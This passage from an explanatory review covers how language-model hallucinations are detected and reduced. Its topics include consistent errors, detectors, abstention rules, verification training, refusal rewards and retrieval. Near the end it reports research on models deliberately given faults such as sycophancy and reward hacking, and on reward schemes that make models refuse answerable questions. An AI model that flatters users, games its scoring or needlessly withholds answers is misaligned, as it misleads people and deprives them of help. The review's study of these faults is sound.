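The training modestly improved a detector that reads the model's internal vectors, raising its average macro-F1 by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points across four models. The training helped more on unfamiliar questions. When Mi and colleagues trained this detector on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, the improvement was 2.6 to 4.3 points with the smaller of their two Llama models. Using both classifiers after training added little and nearly doubled the computation needed to run the model.

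The method also forces the model to answer yes or no, even when "I don't know" would be more accurate, which Mi and colleagues acknowledge can add noise to the training. Users without access to a model's internal data can still ask it to judge its own answer. A "No" is a good reason to check the fact elsewhere, but a "Yes" is weaker evidence because a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in both the answer and the judgement.

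## Errors the model repeats consistently

Suppose a model gives William T. Freeman's birth year as 1955 in 95 percent of its answers and as 1960 in the rest. Both years are wrong. Two independent answers disagree with a probability of 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²), or 9.5 percent, so comparing one pair usually misses the error. If the model gives 1955 every time, no two answers disagree, and comparing more of them doesn't reveal the error.

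Tests for self-contradiction cannot distinguish an error the model repeats every time from a correct answer it gives every time, so they miss many factual errors, as *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls these consistent errors "stubborn", and *The Detectability Gap* (2026) distinguishes "ghost" hallucinations, which repeat, from "flickering" ones, which change from sample to sample.

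### Stable accuracy, changing answers

Ganesh and colleagues used eight benchmarks to measure how many of the errors made by 16 open models from six families were consistent. They asked each question in 10 to 50 equivalent forms. On Med-HALT they shuffled the answer options, and on TruthfulQA they shuffled the six worked examples before the question. Where neither change was possible, they used a program to paraphrase the text.

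Ambiguity and self-consistency measure how much a model's choices vary across prompts for the same question. Ambiguity is the share of questions in a benchmark on which at least two prompts produce different choices. Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts for a single question produce the same choice. An answer counts as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. If 18 of 20 prompts produce one choice and two produce another, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the answer is stable. With a split of 17 to 3, it is 0.745, so the answer is unstable. Both questions count towards ambiguity, because a single deviating prompt is enough.

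| Model | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8 ± 0.4% | 60.5% | 33.0 ± 1.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6 ± 0.2% | 31.0% | 39.3 ± 0.8% | 17.1% |
| Pythia-12B | 28.2 ± 0.4% | 50.1% | 20.3 ± 0.9% | 19.6% |
| Bloom-3B | 28.0 ± 1.4% | 70.1% | 25.6 ± 1.2% | 16.2% |

The figures after the ± are standard deviations across prompts. Accuracy can stay almost constant while many answers change, because reordering the options turns some right answers into wrong ones and about as many wrong answers into right ones. The paper's headline claim for Med-HALT is that accuracy varies by less than half a percentage point while more than half the answers change. Strictly, this describes only four of the 16 models, but the largest standard deviation was just 1.42 points.

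The first two models in the table have nearly the same accuracy on Med-HALT, but Llama 2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions. This difference would not appear in a benchmark that reports only accuracy.

Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, which makes sense because a model can learn the benchmark's misconceptions from many web pages. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. The contrast with Med-HALT may be partly due to the method, because the TruthfulQA test shuffled worked examples, which leaves the question unchanged, while the Med-HALT test shuffled the answer options, which moves the right answer.

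A stable error can be more dangerous than an unstable one. In a Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version both chose the wrong drug under the default prompt. Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options were reordered, which would have alerted a doctor who asked again. The Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

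Some consistent errors do not come from learned falsehoods. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) found that when asked for an obscure person's occupation, GPT-4o sometimes settled on a common answer such as "politician" and repeated it confidently. Some Med-HALT questions also refer to an image that the dataset does not include, so a stable wrong diagnosis may be due more to the question than to the model.

The study by Ganesh and colleagues is limited to non-commercial models, from GPT-J (2021) to Llama 3 (2024), and to multiple-choice questions, whereas most users let a model write freely. Nobody checked whether the automatic paraphrases preserved the meaning of the originals.

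### What detectors respond to

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. They calculated four scores for each answer: its perplexity, the entropy across the options, the similarity between the internal vectors of the question and answer, and the probability that the model replies "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. For each model, they averaged each score separately over right and wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed systematically across the 16 models. They repeated this for stable and unstable answers.

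The experiment tested four scores on three benchmarks, giving 12 comparisons between stable and unstable answers and 12 between right and wrong ones. The scores differed significantly in 11 of the stability comparisons and six of the correctness comparisons, none of those six on TruthfulQA. The scores therefore seem to track consistency more than correctness, though they do track correctness to some extent. Statistical significance doesn't measure the size of these differences. None of the four scores compares sampled answers, so the experiment did not test methods such as semantic entropy.

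In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer counted as a consistent error only if all 16 answers had the same meaning. This rule is strict, because an answer that a model gives 95 percent of the time would pass it less than half the time.

They then built one test set in which all the errors were consistent and another in which none were, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows the range of AUROC scores for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two question sets, SciQ (science exam questions) and TriviaQA.

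| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost automatically from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. If 16 answers agree, ten new ones will probably agree too, so their entropy will be close to zero. Some right answers vary more and so look more suspicious than the errors, which is how a score can fall below 0.5. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples and still did worse on consistent errors. *The Detectability Gap* reports a similar drop for a signal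 taken from a single generation.

### Correct answers that change

Consistent errors also occur in much more capable models. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant details, and wrote three variants for each. They scored the agreement between the original answer and the three new ones from 0 to 1.

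| Agreement | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

A filter that accepted only high-agreement answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 percent but let through 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, or about 60 percent. The 23,170 observations come from repeated tests of the same 800 questions, so they are far from independent.

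Zhang and colleagues stress that the result hardly depends on the threshold. For multiple-choice questions, this is mostly because few scores are possible. Four answers that split three to one score 0.59, and the only higher score is 1, so every threshold from 0.6 upwards selects the same answers.

They also report that 77.7 percent of the consistent errors (942 of 1,213) were identical across all variants. Exactly 942 of the consistent errors came from the multiple-choice sets, and the other 271 came from the set with free-form answers. The percentage therefore probably reflects how they compared free-form answers, and is weak evidence about how firmly the models held to their errors.

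The lower row of the table shows the opposite failure. Of the 2,378 unstable answers, 1,577 were correct, so a detector that flagged every unstable answer would be wrong about two times in three. Instability is still useful for deciding which answers to check, because unstable answers were wrong almost six times as often as stable ones. It would be a bad basis for automatic deletion, because most of the deleted answers would be correct.

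Ganesh and colleagues go further and class an unstable correct answer as randomness, because another user's wording could produce a false one. By their count, models that scored 25 to 30 percent on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT gave stable correct answers to only 15 to 20 percent of the questions. This is a good way to judge a model, but someone reading a single answer mainly wants to know whether it is true.

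### Whether better models make fewer consistent errors

Tan and colleagues counted consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as model size increased, while consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors were consistent.

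The number of consistent errors can stay the same across model sizes even if the errors themselves change. A larger model might correct some of a smaller model's consistent errors but repeat a single wrong answer to other questions that the smaller model had answered inconsistently. Tracking individual questions across models would show how often each happens.

Chauhan's results offer some indirect support. He compared detectors that measure agreement, detectors that use token probabilities, and language models acting as judges. On TriviaQA, the best detector of each type had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.84 for Llama 3 8B, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.63 to 0.67 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One would expect this gap if more of the stronger models' errors were consistent. But on PopQA, the best detector did slightly better on GPT-4o (0.80) than on Llama (0.77), so the pattern depends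 on the questions.

Training may matter as well as size. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions and give preferred answers. They asked each model 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors and the trained versions between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. When the trained versions answered these questions ten more times, they gave the same wrong answer in 68.4 percent of cases.

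The chat format of the prompts caused part of the increase. In a separate comparison of three models without that format, the trained versions still made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as the base models, so the training itself probably explains much of the increase.

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on the trained versions. It is unclear how widely this applies, because the paper describes drawing samples only for errors with a probability above 0.95. Even in the trained versions, at least 83 percent of errors had a probability below that level.

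These studies suggest that consistent errors make up a growing share of the remaining errors, but none compares successive frontier models from one company on the same questions. The finance results show that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 still make many consistent errors, but not whether their predecessors made more.

### Asking a different model

When a model repeats an error consistently, another model may have learned the correct answer or a different wrong one. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. This suggests that comparing a model's answers with those of a second model would expose most consistent errors.

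*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. If the models had chosen randomly among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time, but they agreed substantially more often. Two closely related Llama models agreed 97 percent of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Replacing both models with more accurate ones may therefore make the second a less independent check on the first.

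The two results can both be true because one measures how often a second model also gets the question wrong, and the other measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If one model makes 100 consistent errors and a second model answers 84 of those questions correctly, only 16 shared failures remain. If the second model gives the same wrong answer to 60 percent of those 16, the models share only about 10 of the 100 errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two in one measure. It pairs sampled answers from two models and, among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way.

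GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from different companies, but both were wrong on 282 of 4,264 test items in the finance study. Zhang and colleagues would have expected about 45 if the models' errors had been independent. In 159 of the 282 cases, both models were also consistent. Some questions are hard for every model, which would produce shared errors even without shared misconceptions. Whatever the cause, these errors can mislead a user who relies on agreement between models.

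When nearly all models give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same supposedly wrong option. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

Agreement among models should count as evidence only if they answered separately. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) had six models exchange answers over five rounds and found that false claims could spread until the group agreed on them. A defence that included outside fact-checking, lower weight for unreliable models and isolation of the worst ones reduced the hallucination rate from 11.8 to 7.2 percent. This result does not show how much the fact-checking alone contributed.

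A second model can also judge an answer instead of producing its own. In Chauhan's tests on TriviaQA, GPT-4o detected Llama 3 8B's errors better than the best measure of agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.844 against 0.810. For GPT-4o's own errors, the best judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.651, no better than the 0.653 from comparing samples. A judge with much more knowledge than the generator is a useful check, but no such judge is available for the strongest models.

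Chauhan tested the three models on 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset, and they gave confident, invented answers to about 90 percent. Nearly every detection method failed on these questions, and none reached an AUROC above 0.59 on any model. He recommends that a system decline such questions before trying to score an answer.

### Reading internal states

Classifiers trained on internal states were the best single-model detectors of consistent errors in the tests by Tan and colleagues, but they still did worse than on inconsistent errors. To improve them, Tan and colleagues had a second model read the question and the first model's answer. They trained another classifier on the second model's internal states and combined the two scores:

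score = (1 − λ) · first model's score + λ · second model's score

The weight λ was the value that worked best on a separate set of examples. With this addition, the AUROC for consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same set. The second model processes the answer only once, so this takes much less computation than drawing ten or twenty samples.

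One comparison used four models as readers of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. The original classifier scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one instead raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight on the reader was 1, so Qwen2.5-7B's internal states added nothing. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from using a stronger reader, not only from combining two models.

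Classifiers can become much less accurate on unfamiliar questions. Chauhan trained one on Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.72. On the unanswerable questions, its AUROC fell to 0.44. A classifier that used an earlier layer reached 0.63 on them, so the model's internal states contained some information about these errors, but too little to rely on.

### The model's own hedging

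*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models sound unsure when they are wrong, using 142 factual questions and five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and one that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Across both versions, they used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, so checking only hedged answers would catch about a quarter of the errors. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40.2 percent of the time. The AUROC of 0.56 is barely better than chance.

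The models hedged 27.3 percent of their wrong answers to questions that lacked essential information and 22.3 percent of their wrong answers to complete questions. The difference was not statistically significant.

The exact percentages depend on how the raters classified the wording. They put "likely" in the same middle category as plain statements, so some answers counted as unhedged did express mild doubt. The raters' agreement on the wording was also poor at first, and they had to score it again. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw.

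Sadi and colleagues planned to ask the questions repeatedly but did not, so their results don't show how many of the unhedged errors were consistent. The high probabilities in Huang and colleagues' study might suggest that models hedge consistent errors least. If so, wording would be an even weaker warning of these errors than the average implies.

### Checking against outside sources

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes comparison with external evidence as the most direct way to detect false information that a model has learned. An encyclopedia with Freeman's correct birth year would show that 1955 is wrong, however often the model repeated it. This works only if the source covers the fact and doesn't contain the same mistake, which is less certain for popular misconceptions.

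Sources can also contradict each other. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes models that received conflicting evidence and consistently gave answers that matched one side. These answers were as stable across samples as answers to questions with clear evidence, so their agreement did not reveal the conflict. The paper suggests checking the sources for contradictions before the model answers.

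Retrieval can introduce inconsistencies of its own, because a slightly different question may retrieve a different document. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with keyword search. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, paraphrasing changed the retrieved document for 73 percent of the questions with unstable answers and 27 percent of those with stable, correct answers.

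In one case, the model had usually chosen a statement that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. Some paraphrases retrieved a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model then corrected itself, but with the others it kept the wrong year. Self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45, so a test for disagreement could now detect the error.

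## Removing contradictions and preventing them

An editor can tell from a contradiction that something is wrong, but not what to write instead. ChatGPT gave two birth years for William T. Freeman and both were false, so keeping either sentence whole would have left an error in the text. Mündler and colleagues therefore have the judge delete the disputed detail and keep the rest.

The judge receives the preceding text, the original sentence and the sentence that contradicts it, with instructions to remove the conflicting information, keep as much of the rest as possible and add nothing that isn't in the original sentence. For Freeman, this left only the statement that he was born in the United States.

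One revision may not be enough, because the judge can leave part of a conflict in place and a sentence with several facts can contain more than one conflict. The program therefore generates new second sentences for the revised text, tests them and revises again, for three rounds in total. It then drops any sentence the judge still flags. The table shows the results when ChatGPT acted as both generator and judge.

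| Stage | Contradictions removed | Informative sentences kept | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 69.3% | 101.6% | 0.42 |
| After round 2 | 74.5% | 102.2% | 0.45 |
| After round 3 | 75.8% | 102.3% | 0.46 |
| After dropping the sentences still flagged | 89.5% | 100.8% | 0.44 |
| Dropping every flagged sentence at the start | 94.8% | 89.4% | 0.72 |

Perplexity here measures fluency, and an increase means that the text is less natural when scored by another language model. The original descriptions had a perplexity of 5.72, so all of these increases are modest.

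Most of the reduction in contradictions comes from the first round of revision. The second and third rounds together add 6.5 percentage points, and the final deletion adds 13.7. Revising once and then deleting whatever the judge still flags might work nearly as well with fewer tokens, but Mündler and colleagues did not report that combination.

Dropping every flagged sentence at the start removes more contradictions than the full procedure does. At ChatGPT's rate of 177 contradictions per 1,000 sentences, about 9 would remain instead of about 19. But it also removes more than a tenth of the informative sentences, probably because a sentence with a disputed date often also contains an undisputed fact.

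The procedure can remove only the contradictions that the judge detects. With Vicuna-13B as the judge, recall on ChatGPT's text was 25.1 percent, and the procedure removed 25.5 percent of the contradictions. With Llama 2, recall was 45.8 percent, and the procedure removed 44.4 percent.

### Whether deletion makes a text truer

The share of informative sentences can exceed 100 percent because Mündler and colleagues count a sentence as informative if it does not trigger a contradiction. A flagged sentence that no longer triggers one after revision therefore adds to the count, even if it is false.

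One of their examples shows that removing a contradiction can leave a false claim in place. Vicuna-13B described "American Life" as a song from a 1986 album by the rock band Yes. It gave the song's highest position in the American charts as 9 in one sentence and 21 in another. The revision kept only the claim that the song charted. Yes never released an album of that name, so the revised sentence is still a false claim about an invented song, but it is vaguer and therefore harder to contradict.

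Mündler and colleagues also claim that removing the conflicting information from a contradictory pair of sentences "strictly decreases non-factuality". This is true of the pair but not always of the text. If the error is in the second sentence, which the reader never sees, the revision removes true information from the text without correcting any of its errors.

This happened with the television series *Black Mirror*. Vicuna-13B correctly wrote that it debuted on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix, but the second sentence put the 2011 debut on Netflix. The revision kept only the move to Netflix, removing both the correct channel and the year, which was the same in both sentences.

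Suppose a text makes ten claims, nine of them true. Deleting the false claim removes the only error, but deleting a true one raises the share of false claims from one in ten to one in nine. If the judge only deletes claims, the number of false ones cannot rise, but it can stay the same, so "strictly" is too strong.

Deletion probably still helps on average. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, ChatGPT detected about 147 contradictions, and in about 93 of them both sentences were non-factual. If the original sentence is the false one in half of the other 54, the revisions remove 120 false details and 27 true ones. Revising the 28 false alarms could remove another 28 true details, but the revisions would still remove more than two false details for each true one. The real ratio may be lower, since some claims labelled non-factual were only unverifiable. A direct test would check the facts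 in each text before and after revision.

Sometimes the revision deletes too little. Vicuna-13B wrote that the actress Naomi Watts was married to Liev Schreiber from 2007 to 2021. The revision deleted the years but kept the marriage, although the two were a couple for about eleven years and never married. The inconsistent dates were a sign that the whole claim needed checking, but the judge had instructions to remove only the conflict.

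### Declining to answer when samples disagree

When a short answer consists only of the disputed detail, deleting that detail leaves nothing, so the system has to abstain instead. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) test a rule for when to abstain. The model answers once at temperature 0, then several more times at temperature 1. The system returns the first answer if at least half of the later ones support it, and otherwise abstains.

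Suppose a model first gives Freeman's birth year as 1955, and six of ten extra answers agree. The rule accepts 1955, which is wrong. Requiring seven supporting answers would prevent this error, but it would also withhold any correct answer that only six support.

Chance also affects which answers are accepted when support is close to the threshold. If a model gives its first answer 60 percent of the time, a rule that requires support from at least five of ten extra answers will accept it in about 83 percent of trials. If the model gives that answer 40 percent of the time, the rule will still accept it in about 37 percent of trials. The rule will almost always accept an error that the model repeats consistently.

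Altinisik and colleagues applied the rule to several open models on TriviaQA. The table converts their percentages into counts per 1,000 questions. A correct answer counts as withheld if the original model gave it and the rule suppressed it.

| Model | Wrong answers without the rule | Wrong answers with the rule | Errors avoided | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 220 | 113 | 107 | 44 |
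| Gemma 3 12B | 231 | 137 | 94 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 148 | 21 | 127 | 215 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 405 | 17 | 388 | 406 |

With Gemma 2 9B, the rule avoids more than two errors for each correct answer it withholds, so it is worthwhile unless users mind a needless refusal much more than a wrong answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, it withholds 215 correct answers to avoid 127 errors, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is plausible for questions about drug doses but implausible for a pub quiz.

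The large difference between the models is probably due more to the judge than to the rule. Altinisik and colleagues observed that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to recognise whether two answers were consistent, and they suggest using a more capable judge. Their judging prompt compares the person, place or organisation that each answer names, but not dates or numbers, so it would have to change before the rule could be used on Freeman's birth year.

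Such a rule may be less useful for models that reason before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with and without a chain of reasoning, keeping the prompt and sampling settings the same. With reasoning, the models were wrong less often, but their wrong answers were more likely to agree with each other. The study tested majority voting, in which the most common answer wins, but this pattern should also weaken abstention. There would be fewer errors to catch, and a larger share of them would have enough agreement to pass.

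### Training a model to check itself

Sampling again for every question is slow and takes a lot of compute, so developers have tried to train models to be cautious instead. In the simplest method, knowledge probing, they have a model answer a set of training questions, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know" and train it on the result. Altinisik and colleagues compare this with their own method, VeriFY, which trains a model to write out a check before it answers.

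In one of their training examples, the question is who was president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared. The model first answers Dwight D. Eisenhower. A more capable model then writes a verification question about which American leader held office in the year the comic strip first appeared. The first model answers this question without its earlier answer in the prompt and gives Harry S. Truman. It then answers the original question again, with the verification question and its answer in the prompt, and again gives Truman. Because the answers Eisenhower and Truman conflict, the example ends with a refusal.

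Truman is correct, so the training example teaches the model to withhold an answer it has just found. This makes sense if the model is to learn a general rule, because the model will have no answer key when someone uses it, and the second answer will not always be right.

Altinisik and colleagues used an answer key to select their training examples. They kept an example only if the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second disagreed. This gives the model a clear training signal, but it discards every case in which the model repeated a wrong answer. The model is therefore never trained to doubt a first answer that the second agrees with.

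Ordinary training raises the probability of every token in an example, so a model trained on the *Peanuts* example would also learn to write the false first answer, "Eisenhower". To prevent this, Altinisik and colleagues leave the false parts out of the training objective. The name stays in the context for the steps that follow, but training does not reward the model for producing it. In a stricter version called span masking, they leave out everything up to and including the last false part.

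The next table shows the results per 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with span masking for VeriFY.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B: wrong | Gemma 2 9B: correct withheld | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Llama 3.1 8B: correct withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 220 | – | 148 | – |
| Agreement between samples | 113 | 44 | 21 | 215 |
| Knowledge probing | 69 | 134 | 95 | 88 |
| VeriFY | 100 | 45 | 97 | 53 |

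Gemma 2 9B gave the fewest wrong answers with knowledge probing, but it withheld three times as many correct ones as with VeriFY. Llama 3.1 8B gave almost the same number of wrong answers with either method, but it withheld fewer correct ones with VeriFY.

VeriFY's advantage over sampling is less certain. The two are nearly equal on Gemma 2 9B, and VeriFY's much better balance on Llama may be due to the weak judge in the sampling method. On HotpotQA, which was not used in training, 54.3 percent of the answers Gemma 2 9B gave after VeriFY were correct, compared with 55.9 percent for sampling. VeriFY's main benefit is that a trained model needs only one response per question, though a longer one.

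Altinisik and colleagues also trained models on the complete examples, including the false parts. They took the results as a sign that this reinforces false content, because these models withheld more correct answers. But in five of the eight models, training on the complete examples also produced fewer wrong answers than leaving out only the false parts. That looks more like extra caution than learned falsehoods. A better test would be to check whether the trained models repeat the specific false answers in their training data.

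The examples do not transfer well between families of models. In tests by Altinisik and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B declined about 15 of 1,000 questions after training on examples generated by Qwen2.5 7B, compared with about 168 when the examples came from the smaller Gemma 2 2B. A developer applying the method to a new family therefore has to generate new training data.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

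In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. A common version called GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for all the answers to that question. The rewards therefore determine whether the model learns to refuse rather than guess.

*TruthRL* (2025) explains why a simple reward for correctness fails to teach a model to refuse rather than answer wrongly. Suppose that two of eight attempts are right, two are refusals and four are wrong. If a right answer earns 1 and a refusal or wrong answer earns −1, the average is −0.5. Refusals and wrong answers are both 0.5 below it, so training discourages them equally. If a refusal earns 0 instead, the average rises to −0.25. Refusals are then 0.25 above it and wrong answers 0.75 below, so training favours refusals over errors while still favouring right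 answers most.

According to *KARL* (2026), fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer can make a model abstain so much early in training that it never recovers. When the model cannot yet answer a question, its attempts are all either wrong or refusals, and the refusals always earn a higher reward. Once all the attempts in a group are refusals, they earn the same reward, so none is better than average and the model has nothing to learn from. It may then keep refusing questions that it could have learned to answer.

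*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for a refusal directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Even with a well-chosen reward, training requires an answer key to mark answers right or wrong.

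### When agreement becomes the goal

Consistency is an appealing goal because answer keys are expensive and many questions have none. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should treat consistency between a model's outputs as an objective in its own right, and that many existing training methods are already special cases of this approach. A model that gives incompatible answers must be wrong at least once, so there is a case for penalising it. But the model can remove the conflict by settling on either answer, including a wrong one.

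One such method, test-time reinforcement learning, has a model answer a question many times and rewards the answers that match the majority. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses how this changes the probabilities of the answers to a single question. In the paper's simplest mathematical model, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sampled answer matches it.

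Suppose again that a model gives Freeman's birth year as 1955 in 60 percent of its answers, 1960 in 30 percent and the correct 1957 in 10 percent. The rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the average reward is:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

The differences from the average are +0.14 for 1955, −0.16 for 1960 and −0.36 for 1957. Training therefore makes 1955 more likely and the other two years less likely, with the largest proportional drop for 1957, the correct year. If each training step multiplies a year's probability by *e* raised to the power of its difference, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, after five steps the model gives 1955 about 97 percent of the time and 1957 less than half a percent.

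In this example, which uses a large step size, training reduces how often two independent answers disagree from 54 percent to 6 percent and lowers semantic entropy from 0.90 to 0.15. The answer is as wrong as before, but a detector that relies on disagreement would now probably miss it.

If 1957 had been the most common answer at the start, the same training would have made the model reliably correct. Training for agreement can therefore raise average accuracy if the most common answer is usually right, but it also makes the remaining errors consistent.

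A bonus for rare answers can prevent the collapse. Hwang and Hwang tested one on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Compared with the same training without a bonus, it kept more correct answers among the samples and raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but lowered the chance that a single attempt was right. They prove that a bonus that treats all answers alike cannot change which answers are more common than others. Such a bonus could keep 1957 among the samples but could not make it the most common answer, so a verifier or an outside source would still have to pick it out.

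Africa and Mani (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that training for consistency can reinforce a fault. They deliberately gave open models one of several faults and then applied seven consistency methods, for a total of 108 faulty models. In one method, a model writes three responses and then trains on the one whose tokens it gave the highest average probability.

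The fault closest to hallucination was sycophancy, in which a model confirms a user's wrong answer. For example, a sycophantic model would agree with a user who suggests that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, although the correct answer is 6. All seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Depending on the method, 12 to 42 percent of the training runs reduced it.

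Other faults usually became rarer. In 80 percent of runs, two of the methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in a task's scoring. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to strengthen faults that are stable across prompts and samples and to suppress the rest. If so, it would remove errors that contradiction tests can already detect and strengthen the ones they miss.

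They also derive a condition for methods that score several responses and train on the best. Choosing the highest-scoring response makes faults more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to be faulty, and less common if they are less likely to be. Choosing from more responses strengthens either effect. A developer can check which case applies before training by labelling a small sample of responses as right or wrong and comparing their scores.

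Selecting responses was not the main cause of most effects, however. Much of the reduction in the less stable faults also appeared when Africa and Mani trained models on their own responses without selecting among them, although selection and self-revision did contribute to the rise in sycophancy. The models' faults were also artificial, and the sycophancy test covered one narrow kind of arithmetic. The results show that consistency training can entrench false answers, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

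Unlike training on agreement alone, VeriFY avoids some of this danger because Altinisik and colleagues use reference answers to select the training examples. Agreement counts as success in their data only if the answer is also correct.

### Adding retrieval

None of these methods supplies facts that the model lacks. In one of the 2023 examples, ChatGPT placed Skopje, the capital of North Macedonia, in the center of the country and then in the north. The second answer is right, but the two answers alone don't show this, so the revision kept only the city's position on the river Vardar. With a map or an encyclopedia, the judge could have corrected the sentence instead of shortening it.

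Retrieval can also correct outdated facts and errors that a model repeats every time. When Mündler and colleagues supplied documents for the questions in PopQA, the share of answers with a detected contradiction fell from 18.2 to 12.7 percent for ChatGPT and from 38.0 to 21.5 percent for Llama 2. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may use retrieved text better.

These percentages measure contradictions, not factual accuracy. A document with a wrong date could make a model give that date consistently, which would count as an improvement on the test.

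Checking a finished answer with retrieval requires matching its claims well to evidence. The retrieval method that Cherif tested on small models gave nearly every answer a suspicion score of about 0.94, whether the answer was right or wrong. The score is one minus the average support found for the answer's claims, so the method found almost no support even for correct answers. Such a checker would flag most true statements. The fault could lie in the search, the comparison of claims with evidence, or the way the program splits an answer into claims.

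Contradiction tests and retrieval work best together when the cost of searching matters. A system can test each fact for contradictions, then search for evidence only on those that fail. Online text could settle about 115 of ChatGPT's 177 contradictions per 1,000 sentences. The system could replace the disputed detail in these with the correct one and cite the source. It could delete the other 62 or mark them as uncertain.

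Searching only when a model's answers disagree saves searches but misses consistent errors. In the finance tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, about 60 percent of the errors came with high agreement among the answers, so this method would have left them uncorrected. When a mistake would be serious, as with a drug dose or a legal deadline, the system should search even if the model's answers agree.

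The contradiction test is also worth repeating after the search. If the model still gives different answers when given a retrieved document, the document may not contain the fact, and the system can search again or decline to answer.

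## Measuring hallucination rates

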